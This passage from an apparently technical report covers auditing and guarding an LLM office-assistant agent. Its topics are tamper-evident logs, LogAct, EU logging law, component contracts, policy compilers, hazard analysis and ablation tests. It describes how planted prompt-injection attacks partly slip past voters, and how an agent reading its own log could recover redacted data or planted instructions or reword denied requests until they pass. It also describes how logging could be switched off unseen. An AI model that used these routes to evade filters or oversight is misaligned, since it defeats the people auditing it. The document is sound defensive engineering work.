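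Suppose entry 1 is the proposed email to the lawyer, entry 2 is the filter's *deny* and entry 3 is the gate's decision. An intruder changes entry 2 to *allow*. When a reviewer with the key recomputes the second tag, the result doesn't match the stored tag. The intruder can't produce a matching tag without the key, and replacing the second tag would also invalidate the third.

| Event | Does the chain expose it? |
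|---|---|
| Someone without the key alters an entry, or deletes one from the middle | Yes, because a tag no longer matches |
| Someone deletes the newest entries | Only if a copy of the latest tag exists elsewhere |
| Someone with the key alters an entry and recomputes all later tags | Only if a copy of one of the later tags exists elsewhere |
| A component writes a false entry | No |
| A component never writes an entry | No |

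The last row applies to Copilot. If Microsoft's log had used such a chain, every tag would have matched, because the missing file references were never part of any entry. Numbering the entries would not have helped either, because the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

To find events missing from the log, a reviewer needs a second record from a different part of the system. If the mail server accepted 212 messages from the office assistant and the log shows 209 releases, three messages went out without passing through the logged gate. The comparison works only if the two records are produced independently, because a mail server count copied from the agent's own log would always match that log.

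### LogAct, where the log comes before the action

A harness that logs an action afterwards can crash between sending an email and recording it. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, reverse the order. In their design, published in April by a team at Meta, the log is the only route by which a proposal reaches the component that acts:

1. The *driver* asks the model for the next action and appends the proposal to the log as an *intention*.
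2. One or more *voters*, which can be fixed rules or language models, read the intention and append their votes.
3. The *decider* reads the votes, applies a precedence rule and appends either *commit* or *abort*.
4. The *executor* reads the commit, carries out the action and appends the result. After an abort, the driver asks the model for something else.

Every entry has a position, a time and a type, and each component may read or append only certain types. For instance, the executor can't append a vote. Administrators change the rules by appending *policy* entries to the same log. A reviewer can therefore see from the order of the entries which policy applied when the voters judged the email to the lawyer.

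Balakrishnan and colleagues define two properties. Let *I_1, …, I_n* be the committed intentions, *E_0* the state of the outside systems at the start, and *E_k* their state after the first *k* intentions. The log is *consistent* with the world if each *E_k* is what results from faithfully executing *I_1* to *I_k* on *E_0*. The system is *safe* if every *E_k* satisfies the administrator's requirements *S*. Voters make mistakes and enforce only an approximation of *S*, so in practice the system offers a weaker property, *Enforced-Safety*. What a wrong vote costs depends on what the approved action changes:

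| The action changes | Log still matches events | Voters still enforce their rules |
|---|---|---|
| Outside systems only | Yes | Yes |
| The executor | Perhaps not, because it may report false results | Yes |
| The voters or the decider | Yes | Perhaps not |

Balakrishnan and colleagues consider the third case the worst because it may make all later checks worthless. For a reviewer, the second is at least as bad, since the log looks normal but is false. They suggest comparing the log with the outside systems, which again requires a second record. They run the voters and the decider on separate infrastructure that the executor can't reach to prevent the third case.

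The design allows for a user who may ask for something harmful and a model that may propose anything, but it depends on a log that never loses an entry and is almost always available. No action can start until its intention is in the log, so the system fails closed, and an outage of the log stops the agent. The definition of consistency initially assumes that only this agent changes the outside systems. When Balakrishnan and colleagues drop that assumption, a voter can no longer rely on the current state of a database, because someone may change it before the executor acts. The voter must instead judge whether the proposed action itself includes the necessary check, similar to the recheck before sending an approved email.

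Logging added little overhead. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes of log, of which 70 were the agent's initial instructions. The checks added more overhead, as a test on AgentDojo showed. This benchmark plants instructions in the data that an agent reads, and the agent in the test used a language model from 2024.

| Voters | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Average time |
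|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Fixed rules, with a model that can overrule a denial | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |

The third setup uses a permit-wins rule, which worked well here but could let a deceived model overrule a correct denial. The low attack rate is also weak evidence about new attacks, because the team had a language model write the rules after examining the agent's runs on this benchmark. A newer model without voters completed 91.8% of the harmless tasks, and no attack on it succeeded.

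In the remaining 1.4% of attacks, the agent only had to give a certain answer, without using a tool. LogAct recorded the model's output but created no intention for the voters to judge. A private detail in a chat reply would get through the same way, so the office assistant would still need an output filter.

A single logged intention can also cover many actions, because LogAct's agents may propose whole programs. In one experiment, one entry authorised a loop over 816 folders. The log contains the program and a summary of its result, but no list of the files it read. To find out whether the program read a particular file, a reviewer would have to check the file server's log.

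### What the log itself reveals

A more detailed log lets a reviewer answer more questions, but it also holds more private data. When the content filter blocks the draft to the lawyer, the account number stays inside the company, but a log that stores the full draft contains a second copy of the number. Administrators and outside auditors who had no access to the settlement file may be able to read that copy.

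Some companies therefore keep text out of the main log. Microsoft's audit log contains only metadata about Copilot, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, and investigators collect the prompts through a separate legal search tool. GitHub leaves out the prompts users send to its own Copilot from their computers, and companies that want them have to build their own system to collect them. A reviewer who has only metadata can tell that the filter blocked a message, but not whether it should have.

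### Logging duties and data-protection law

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. An assistant that sends invoices would probably not be classed as high-risk, but it might be if the company used it to rank candidates.

The main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention verdicts, rule versions, or protection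 against tampering. A company could plausibly comply with it and still have a log that doesn't meet the standard for an auditable run.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for the provider. Both articles allow exceptions where other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Default retention periods may be too short. Microsoft keeps its audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, but six months is at least 181 days.

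None of these duties applies yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The guide lists eleven changes, none of which alters the content of the three logging articles.

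The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, lets a company keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires, and people can demand erasure in certain cases. The right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation, so once the AI Act's duty to keep logs applies, the company could usually refuse to erase a required log entry during the minimum period. The exception covers only what the duty requires, which may be the verdict and not the full text of an email. The duty is postponed until December 2027, and until then a company would need another reason to keep the entry, such as the security of its systems or a legal claim.

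datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for planning how long to keep logs. The baseline is a minimum, so it gives a company no permission to keep everything for years.

### Separate stores and deletable keys

Erasure also conflicts with the tamper-evident chain. If the company deletes the text of an entry, the reviewer can't recompute that entry's tag, and a lawful deletion looks the same as tampering. Three remedies reduce the conflict:

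| Remedy | What a reviewer can still establish | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the text before logging it | Which check ran and what it returned | Nobody can later judge whether the verdict was right, and anything the redaction missed stays in the log |
| Keep verdicts and text in separate stores | Everything until the text expires, and the verdicts after that | The verdict store still contains names and addresses |
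| Encrypt the text and delete the key on request | Everything until the deletion, and the verdicts after that | A surviving copy of the key makes the text readable again |

When verdicts and texts are stored separately, the chain covers the verdicts and a digest of each text, so the company can delete a text without changing any tag. A plain digest can still reveal a short text, such as an account number, because someone can calculate the digest of every possible number and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the text before calculating the digest, store the value with the text, and delete both together.

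With deletable keys, the software encrypts each text *e_i* into *c_i* and computes the tag from the encrypted version:

*t_i = MAC_K(t_(i−1) ‖ c_i)*.

After the company destroys the encryption key, nobody can read *e_i*, but *c_i* is unchanged and the chain still verifies. A separate key, *K*, protects the chain and stays in use. This method suits logs with many backups, since the company can destroy one short key instead of finding every copy of the text. One key per message works better than one per person, because the email to the lawyer concerns the employee, the lawyer and the other party to the settlement, and only one of them may ask for erasure.

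For the office assistant, separate stores are probably the better starting point, because they are simpler and limit who can read the text day to day. Keys can be added for the backups. Either way, deletion removes evidence, so the employee whose actions are under review shouldn't be able to order it. Each deletion needs its own log entry, with the action number, the reason and who authorised it.

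### When the agent can read its own log

LogAct lets agents read their logs, which helps after a crash. If the executor stops between a commit and its result, the log shows that the action may have begun but not whether it finished. An automatic retry could send the same email twice. Instead, the restarted executor appends a special entry to the log, and the model then proposes ways to find out what happened. The voters review these proposals like any others.

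Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on a job covering 2,000 folders of a codebase. They stopped a slow agent after 1,184 folders and gave a second agent access to the first one's log. The second agent found where the work had stopped, identified the cause of the delay and, after about half a minute of preparation, completed the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. In another test, a supervising agent read the logs of six coding agents and passed on useful information. The group completed 17% more files with 41% fewer tokens.

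An agent that reads the log can also undo the work of other components. The content filter may have removed an account number from a draft, but the number returns to the context if the agent reads the log entry with the original text. Planted instructions can return in the same way, long after an input filter removed them. Logged reasons for earlier denials may help the agent find wording that passes. If the agent can write to the record it later reads, it can treat a forged entry as an instruction, as Li and colleagues found with the saved transcripts of three coding agents.

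The log therefore needs the same access rules as any other data source. LogAct can restrict which types of entries an agent can read, so an agent recovering from a crash receives intentions and results but no votes. In the folder experiment, the team told the second agent in its prompt to read only the intentions. A permission on the log would enforce that limit even if the agent ignored the prompt. Whatever the agent reads should pass through the input filter again, since the log contains text from outsiders.

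### When someone can switch logging off

A person or agent who can change the logging settings can prevent evidence from being recorded. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, left four kinds of administrative change out of the audit log from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. These included switching off an agent's detailed logging, including its record of conversations, and removing the requirement that users sign in.

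Someone with editing rights could have used both gaps together, opening an agent to anonymous users and turning off the recording of their conversations. Neither change would have appeared in the audit log. The conversations would have been missing from it too, because Copilot's interaction records require a signed-in user. Datadog describes this as a possibility and reports no actual case.

Microsoft had fixed all four events by October. In November, Datadog found that two of them, including the one for switching off detailed logging, were again being logged only sometimes or not at all. A company that had tested its log only in October would have missed this. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

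The office assistant should have no permission to change its own logging, and its mail and file credentials should not give access to the log's settings. When an administrator changes those settings, the entry recording the change has to go to a store that the settings don't control, or the change could erase its own record. The harness can also write a short entry every minute, even when the agent is idle. If an entry is missing, the reviewer can tell that logging stopped. Without these regular entries, a gap could also mean that the agent was idle.

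## Specifying and reviewing the combined design

A log helps a reviewer explain a failure afterwards. To find conflicts before the agent runs, the company has to write down what each component relies on and check that something provides it. In many of the failures described so far, one component relied on another without anyone noticing. For example, a permission rule needed an address that the filter had already replaced.

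### Contracts between components

A *contract* states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Let component *i* have the assumption *A_i* and the guarantee *G_i*, and let *E* stand for what the environment provides, such as a mail server that delivers only to the listed addresses. The contracts fit together if, for every component *i*,

*E* and all *G_j* with *j ≠ i* together imply *A_i*.

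Every assumption therefore needs a provider. Short contracts for the office assistant might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | All outside text passes through it before reaching the model | It removes or flags text that matches its patterns |
| Permission rule | It receives the real recipient, and the agent sends data outside only through the mail tool | It returns *ask* for every outside address |
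| Validator | Its reference data is current | An attachment that passes matches the database rows |
| Gate | All verdicts arrive and concern the final message | It releases a message only if the verdicts and any required approval permit it |
| Memory | Rules that must last are stored outside the text it shortens | Each summary fits the length limit and lets the task continue |
| Log | Every component reports its verdicts | It keeps each reported event unchanged |

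The harness can satisfy most of these assumptions, for instance by sending every tool result through the filter. But the permission rule covers only the mail tool, so it can't stop the agent from publishing a file through a shared link or making the database server send a message. For those cases, the company relies on an instruction at the start of the conversation never to send anything outside without approval. The agent can follow this instruction only while it is still in context. The memory component doesn't guarantee that it will stay there, and its contract assumes that someone has stored lasting rules elsewhere. If nobody has, every component can meet its contract while the combined design depends on an assumption that nothing satisfies.

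The company could pin the rule outside the summary, as Chen proposes. The harness would then guarantee that the rule is present, but not that the model obeys it. A stronger repair would extend the permission rule to every tool that can send data outside the company and give the database account no right to send mail, so that the protection doesn't depend on the model obeying the rule.

The comparison must also follow the order of events. Suppose the filter skips text from memory on the assumption that memory holds only clean text, and memory stores whatever the filter has passed. Each guarantee then depends on the other, and the filter would never check a planted instruction already in memory. The argument works only if one guarantee is established first, for example because the filter scans every text before memory stores it.

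### Guarantees that sometimes fail

A content filter can't guarantee that it catches every account number, so its contract needs a probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe contracts of this kind. If component *i* fails to keep its guarantee with probability *f_i*, then

*Pr(at least one guarantee fails) ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n*.

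This holds whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose that, for one email, the chance of failure is 1% for the filter, 0.1% for the permission rule, 0.5% for the validator, 0.1% for the gate, 2% for memory and 0.3% for the log. The chance that at least one guarantee fails is then at most 4%. It would be 3.95% if the failures were independent, and 2%, the largest single chance, if they overlapped as much as possible. Overlap lowers the chance of failure here, unlike in a stack of filters, because the design requires every guarantee to hold.

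The company has to measure each chance of failure in cases where the component's assumption holds. If nothing in the design provides an assumption, the chance that it fails must therefore be added to the limit separately. Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 19% of the constraints users had set in real sessions. If the email rule were equally likely to disappear, the limit for an email sent after one compaction would rise from 4% to 23%. This limit is for the chance that something the design relies on fails. The chance of harm is lower because most lost rules don't matter to the next action.

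The limit also grows with each email. At 4% per email, it reaches 100% after 25 emails, which is useless to the company. A long run therefore needs much lower failure rates or a check on the overall outcome.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter formula, which adds back the chance that two layers fail together. This matters when several layers use the same language model, but the formula is wrong as printed because it gives an upper limit on safety, not a lower one. If three layers always fail together, in 1% of cases, the system is safe 99% of the time. The simple sum correctly gives a safety of at least 97%. The tighter formula adds 1% for each of the three pairs and gives at least 100%. A company that used it as a lower limit would overstate its protection where failures overlap.

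Their most informative formula multiplies conditional probabilities, *p₁ × p₂|₁ × p₃|₁₂*, where each factor is the chance that a layer's guarantee holds given that the earlier layers' guarantees have held. The formula is exact, but the factors are hard to estimate because each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones. A new model version makes the old estimates obsolete.

### Whether a safe agent needs three layers

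Bensalem and colleagues argue that no design with fewer than three separately certified layers can be adequate. In their example, each layer needs facts that were not available earlier. A caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. A user layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's wishes and the house rules. An operational layer uses the sensors to check whether the robot may act in the current situation, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is taking place. A functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves.

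The argument is right that no check can use facts that don't exist yet. The office assistant has the same problem with a mailing list whose members change after the employee's approval. This justifies checking at several moments, but one component could do all the checks. Bensalem and colleagues would answer that such a component implicitly contains the three stages. That answer protects their claim from counterexamples but weakens it, because the claim no longer specifies how many components a company must build.

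They arrive at three because they divide the facts into three kinds, and they expect systems of several agents to need a fourth, about messages between agents. An email, unlike a robot arm, has no speed or force to control. The natural times to check the office assistant are before it reads outside text, when it proposes an action, and just before the action takes effect. Checking the mail server's confirmation would add a fourth.

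A late check can also use all the information from earlier stages, so a gate could test the whole email just before sending it. Checking earlier saves work and can prevent some harm that occurs before the final check, such as exposure to a planted instruction. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but they acknowledge that such results don't prove their structural argument. They offer a design and illustrative numbers but don't test two layers against three.

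They also note that a layer could satisfy a safety contract by blocking every action. The gate's contract therefore needs a second guarantee, for example that every permitted message is sent within a stated time or a person is told why it wasn't.

### From a written policy to an enforceable rule

A contract such as "returns *ask* for every outside address" is easy to program, but a company's policy usually runs to many pages of prose that somebody has to turn into rules. Three recent systems do this in different ways.

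Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which uses Datalog, a logic language from database research. One of its rules is

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule denies any action that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each event. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so FORGE can trace the influence of untrusted input through any number of steps. FORGE would block the office assistant's email to an outsider if the assistant had read both a supplier's document and the confidential settlement.

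FORGE guarantees that an action denied by the policy never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and receives correct facts. In contract terms, both conditions are assumptions, and an agent that opens its own network connection violates the first. Before deployment, a policy author can search the rules for contradictions and redundancies, though these searches can't settle every question about recursive rules. A language model can translate the written policy into Datalog, but nothing guarantees that the translation is faithful.

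*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) studied how such translations go wrong. Its compiler splits a policy into clauses, has a language model propose rules five times, and keeps the proposals that win a majority vote. Before the vote, ordinary software checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments. This check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals for an airline's policy (37%) and 7 of 53 for a retailer's (13%). One clause required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have continued.

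This check examines one rule at a time. Suppose one rule forbids the office assistant from looking up a contact before the employee confirms the message, and another forbids it from asking for confirmation before it has looked up the contact. Each rule could pass the check, but together they stop all mail. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules with this kind of fault, and their software loaded it without reporting a problem.

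Some rules work but forbid the wrong thing. To find them, Yu and colleagues replay recorded runs of the unprotected agent and count how often each rule would have blocked a call in a run that completed its task. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, and would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests. The same condition blocked none of 44 calls to a different tool, so the repair was to stop applying the rule to payment requests rather than delete it.

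*VEPA* changes its rules during use. After people label some of its decisions as right or wrong, a language model proposes changes, and a deterministic check accepts only sets of valid rules in which no two rules give opposite answers to the same event. Such a set needs no precedence rule, but each rule's conditions must include its exceptions. The check can accept updates that reverse earlier correct decisions, but VEPA counts these reversals and weighs them against the errors that the update fixes.

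A new rule takes effect only after enough supporting cases. VEPA calculates a cautious upper estimate of the rule's error rate from the *s* cases that support it and the *c* that contradict it. Assume that every error rate is equally likely at first. With *c* = 0, the 95% upper estimate is

*U = 1 − 0.05^(1/(s + 1))*.

After 20 supporting cases, *U* is 13%, and it falls below 5% only after 58. This protects the agent from rules based on coincidence. But a dangerous request that occurs twice a year would not produce 58 examples in time, so people should write the rules for rare and severe cases themselves.

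| | FORGE | NOMOS | VEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before a rule takes effect | Search for contradictions and redundant rules | Each rule can work with the available tools, and replay exposes many harmful ones | Rules are valid and never contradict one another |
| Model needed at run time | None, unless a rule calls a classifier | None | One to turn events into structured fields, and optionally one to judge events that no rule covers |
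| Main result | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% (airline) and from 30.8% to 6.9% (retail) | Scores 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best alternative on two benchmarks |
| Main limitation | Harmless tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Up to 76 percentage points fewer harmless tasks completed in one test | The rules eventually covered 80% to 89% of events |

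The results aren't comparable because the systems ran on different agents and tasks. VEPA reports F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed violations and unnecessary refusals. The scores cover only events to which an active rule applied. VEPA's guarantee covers only what happens after a language model has filled in fields such as the recipient's affiliation, so if the model wrongly marks an outside lawyer as internal, the rules will give the wrong answer.

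The airline result for NOMOS is partly due to the agent making fewer changes to bookings, 116 instead of 353, because the gate refused the others. The agent still completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without the gate, though this difference could be due to chance. In the retail test, the number of changes hardly fell, so inactivity can't explain the improvement. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, which is fairer than testing the gate against its own rules.

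Agents complete fewer harmless tasks under both FORGE and NOMOS, and for a similar reason. Legitimate work often depends on something the agent has just read. If the office assistant may write only to addresses the employee has named, it can't answer a customer whose address appears only in a document. In one NOMOS test on workplace chat, repairing a single rule reduced executed attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, a loss that a company would miss if it looked only at the security figure.

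### Finding contradictory and empty rules

NOMOS can find the faulty payment rule only if someone has recorded a payment request. Cedar, the policy language from AWS, allows a more complete search. Its symbolic compiler translates policies into logical formulas for a *solver*, a program that looks for values to make a formula true. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains how to compare two versions of a policy by using the solver to look for a request that one version allows and the other doesn't. If no such request exists, the versions are equivalent.

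Suppose the company rewords its rule on outside mail, including the exception for the law firm, and the new version accidentally applies the exception to contractors as well as employees. Tests that involve only employees would still pass. The solver would return a counterexample, perhaps a contractor writing to the firm, and the author could correct the rule. *Cedar* (2024) describes a rewritten policy that accepted fewer requests than the original until one missing condition was added.

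The same method finds *empty* rules, which no request can match. For example, if a company's staff directory lists only insiders, a permission for recipients who are outside the company and in the directory is empty. An empty prohibition is more dangerous, because it looks like protection but never blocks anything. In a system where any denial overrides a permission, the solver can also find permissions that some prohibition always overrides.

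A company can write many of its requirements as Cedar policies too, as *AutoCedar* (2026) does. One such policy, *R*, might describe the widest access the security team would accept. The solver then checks that *R* allows everything the working policy *P* allows, or *allowed(P) ⊆ allowed(R)*. Whoever edits *P* can make it stricter without asking anyone, but only *R*'s owner can change *R*. *AutoCedar* fixes such targets before a language model writes the policy, so the model can't change them to fit its own mistakes.

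These proofs cover the rules but not the information the rules depend on. If nobody labelled the settlement file as confidential, the system can still send the email even if its rule about confidential files is correct.

### Policies that depend on context

The main objection to formal rules is that many policies use words such as "appropriate", "necessary" or "sensitive", whose meaning depends on the situation. A formal version may cover only the easy cases while giving the false impression that it covers the whole policy.

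In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety gave the agent no requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. But in three benchmarks with explicit rules, for customer service, in-car assistants and medical records, software could enforce 74% of the requirements. A simple check, usually on a tool call's arguments, was enough for 95% of these enforceable requirements.

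The 74% figure probably overstates what is possible for a general-purpose agent. All three benchmarks cover agents with narrow tasks, and Hong and colleagues could analyse only requirements that somebody had already stated clearly. Still, the result is evidence that formal rules can cover more than trivial cases. When the enforceable requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Software checks removed these violations without lowering the share of tasks completed, possibly because a clear refusal lets the agent try a permitted action instead.

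Sometimes a policy is hard to state formally because nobody has decided what it means. The airline's policy in the NOMOS test required the customer's confirmation before a change, but one "yes" could be read as covering a single change or a whole announced batch. If each change needed its own "yes", 66.3% of the unprotected agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" could cover a batch. Leaving the policy as a sentence in a prompt hides the need to choose between these readings, and the model can apply a different one each time.

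The company can split the remaining policies into parts. Suppose employees may send private information outside only for a good reason. Software can test whether the address is outside and whether the file has a privacy label. Doshi and colleagues propose an "unsure" label value, which sends the case to a person instead of treating a missing label as harmless. Only the reason then needs judgement, and the employee can judge it on the approval screen. If a model has to judge it, asking about each rule separately helps, because *SafePyramid* found that models applied written policies better that way.

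### Interactions that no single specification mentions

Even correct rules can interfere with one another, and whoever writes one component may not know which others will run beside it. *Feature-Aware Verification* shows how software can find such conflicts when each feature has its own specification. In its email system, one feature encrypts messages and another forwards them. If a message arrives encrypted and the recipient's program forwards it to someone whose encryption key it doesn't have, the program sends the message in plain text.

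The only relevant requirement in the encryption specification is that a message that arrived encrypted must not leave unencrypted. The specification contains nothing about forwarding. A *model checker*, a program that explores the possible states of a system, runs the combined features and reports any path that breaks a requirement. In the case study, local specifications like this one were enough to find all the known interactions in the email system.

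A similar requirement for the office assistant's approval step could be that the text sent is identical to the text the employee approved. A model checker would then find that a filter placed after the approval step can change the message, even though the requirement doesn't mention filters. The language model is too complex to explore this way, but the company can treat it as a component that may propose any tool call at any time. The checker then tests whether the surrounding software is safe whatever the model does. It will still miss a conflict that breaks no written requirement, such as the holiday reply that revealed an anonymous writer's address.

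Six components form 15 pairs, so a team could review every pair in a few meetings. But if each component can be on or off, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 42 of them have three or more components on. The redaction conflict described earlier needs three components: the filter hides the outside lawyer's address, the permission rule returns an error, and the gate fails open.

Without the filter, the permission rule would read the address and require approval. Without the permission rule, the company would know that nothing checks recipients. If the gate failed closed, the message would not be sent. Reviewers who examined only the filter and the rule would probably find the error, but they might dismiss it, assuming that an error would stop the action.

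The count of 64 also leaves out partial failures. If each component can be on, off or broken, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and more cases if the components can run in different orders. *Feature-Aware Verification* avoids checking each combination separately by giving every feature an on-off variable and exploring all settings in one run. This saves the most computation when the system has few conflicts, because the checker has to cover every combination before it can report that there are none.

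If the company has results for all 64 combinations, it can calculate which settings caused a failure. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues, 2022) defines a cause as a partial list of settings for which every valid combination containing them shows the failure, and for which this would no longer be guaranteed if any one setting were dropped. A cause can include a component that is switched off, such as a missing check, which a search for faulty components would overlook.

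### A hazard analysis of the gate

Model checking needs requirements, and people have to find them first. One method for finding them is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and other fields where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, and ask how each control action could lead to a loss. An action can be missing, wrong, badly timed, or last for the wrong length of time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software that contains machine learning, also includes actions taken in the wrong order.

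For the office assistant's gate, the most important control action is releasing an email:

| Problem with the release | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The gate holds an urgent warning to a customer, and the employee never notices the request | A second person receives the request after 10 minutes |
| Wrong | The gate releases a message whose attachment differs from the approved one | The gate compares the final message with the approval |
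| Too early or too late | The gate releases a message before the filter answers, or a price offer after it has expired | The gate waits for every required verdict and rechecks the dates |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | One approval also releases later messages, or permission ends halfway through a notice to 200 customers | Each approval covers a fixed list of messages, and the gate reports any it didn't send |

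Security reviewers concentrate on harmful actions that get through, so they can easily overlook the first row. Half of the last row also concerns messages that should have gone out. These requirements belong in the gate's contract next to its prohibitions.

Doshi and colleagues applied STPA to their calendar agent in January 2026. They listed the people it affects, what each of them values, and the losses that would follow if the agent ignored those values. To protect privacy, they required that emails not contain private information, such as the personal reason for moving a meeting, unless the user explicitly allows it. They also required the agent to send one email to every attendee directly after each change to a meeting, so that attendees get the news in time. A gate that can only allow or deny actions can't enforce the second requirement, so their design includes a *mustlist* of actions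 that have to happen.

They then described the agent in Alloy, a logic language with a tool that searches all possible runs up to a set length. Without the rules, the search quickly found a run that leaked private data. With the rules in place, it found none. The agent could still move a meeting and inform the attendees. The result holds only for the modelled tools and run lengths, and only if the privacy labels are correct.

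*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) examines a system closer in design to the office assistant. It applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards and has validators, a voting step and a gate for exporting reports. The analysis found that the tool could email a report with unresolved validation errors, fail to log a call to the model, and combine output from different model versions in one report without anyone knowing. All three are conflicts between components, and testing the model's answers would not have revealed them.

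STPA takes considerable effort. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that lead to them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found language models useful for working through the checklist, with people reviewing the results. The company could also start with the few actions it can't undo, such as sending mail and deleting records. The analysis covers only what the diagram includes, so it will miss a connection between two tools if someone forgot to draw it.

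### Testing the design and reviewing changes

Contracts and hazard tables describe how the system should behave. To find out how it does behave, the company can start by switching components off in a test environment. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, did this for a system with three kinds of check. Local checks examine an agent's inputs and tool calls, structural checks compare messages with fixed rules on routes and formats, and semantic checks use a language model to compare messages with each agent's written role. The most restrictive verdict wins. They ran all eight combinations on six benchmarks:

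| Checks switched on | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Structural | 26.4% |
| Semantic | 21.7% |
| Structural and semantic | 22.0% |
| Local | 7.8% |
| Local and structural | 7.7% |
| Local and semantic | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

The semantic checks reduced the attack success rate by 5.4 percentage points on their own, but by only 2.7 points when the local checks were already running, so a component's value depends on the rest of the design. Removing the structural checks from the full system raised the rate by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The structural checks may be unnecessary, or the benchmarks may contain few attacks that use a forbidden route. The company would have to look at individual cases to tell.

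Testing the office assistant with every component on, and then with each one off in turn, takes seven runs. Before each run, the team should write down which cases it expects to change. If nothing changes, the component may be disconnected, as LoopHarness's risk score was when the part that acted on it was missing. Two components may also prevent the same failure, so that it appears only when both are off. For a small set of severe cases, such as a confidential file going to an outsider, all 64 on/off combinations are worth running.

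Next, the team makes each component fail while the others work. The team can have it return an error, return nothing, or answer a minute late, which makes 18 tests for six components. Each test needs an expected result from the contracts. If the filter answers after a minute, the email should still be on hold. If the log is unavailable, the gate should stop irreversible actions, because nobody could review them later. Prohibitions also need a test with missing information, since Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error.

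After every change, the team should replay logged cases and compare the old decisions with the new ones. A change can be a new rule, a different threshold, another tool, or a new version of any model, including the one that writes summaries. One replay is enough to compare fixed rules exactly, but model-based checks need several because their verdicts can differ between runs. Before the change goes live, a person should review every case in which the system would now release something it used to stop, because these cases matter most.

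Yu and colleagues point out limits to replay. If a new rule blocks the third action of a recorded run, the recording continues as before, whereas a real agent would try something else. Replay is therefore suitable for single decisions, but the team still needs complete runs in the test environment. Real logs may also lack the text that a filter has to judge, so the test collection needs invented messages with invented account numbers.

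A result with no misses is stronger evidence when the collection is larger. If *n* independent harmful cases produce no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 300 cases, the true rate could still be 1%, so the test can't support a contract that limits the miss rate to 0.1%. That would take about 3,000 cases with no misses, and even that result would be weak evidence of how often an attacker who looks for new cases would succeed.

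Tests can show that two components disagree, but they can't decide which should prevail. Each such decision needs an owner with the authority to make it:

| Decision | Possible owner |
|---|---|
| May an employee's approval override the filter's denial of an account number? | Head of the legal department |
| Does an email wait or go to a person when the filter breaks? | Head of security |
| May an emergency message bypass the filter? | Manager responsible for customer safety |
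| Which reviewer takes over when an approval request goes unanswered? | Head of the team that uses the assistant |

The owner should record the decision, the reason, the date and the rule version that implements it, and changing that rule should require the owner's consent. Otherwise, whichever developer edits the gate makes the decision, perhaps just by swapping two lines. When a replay shows that the new version would send the settlement draft without asking, the team can check with the owner whether that was intended.
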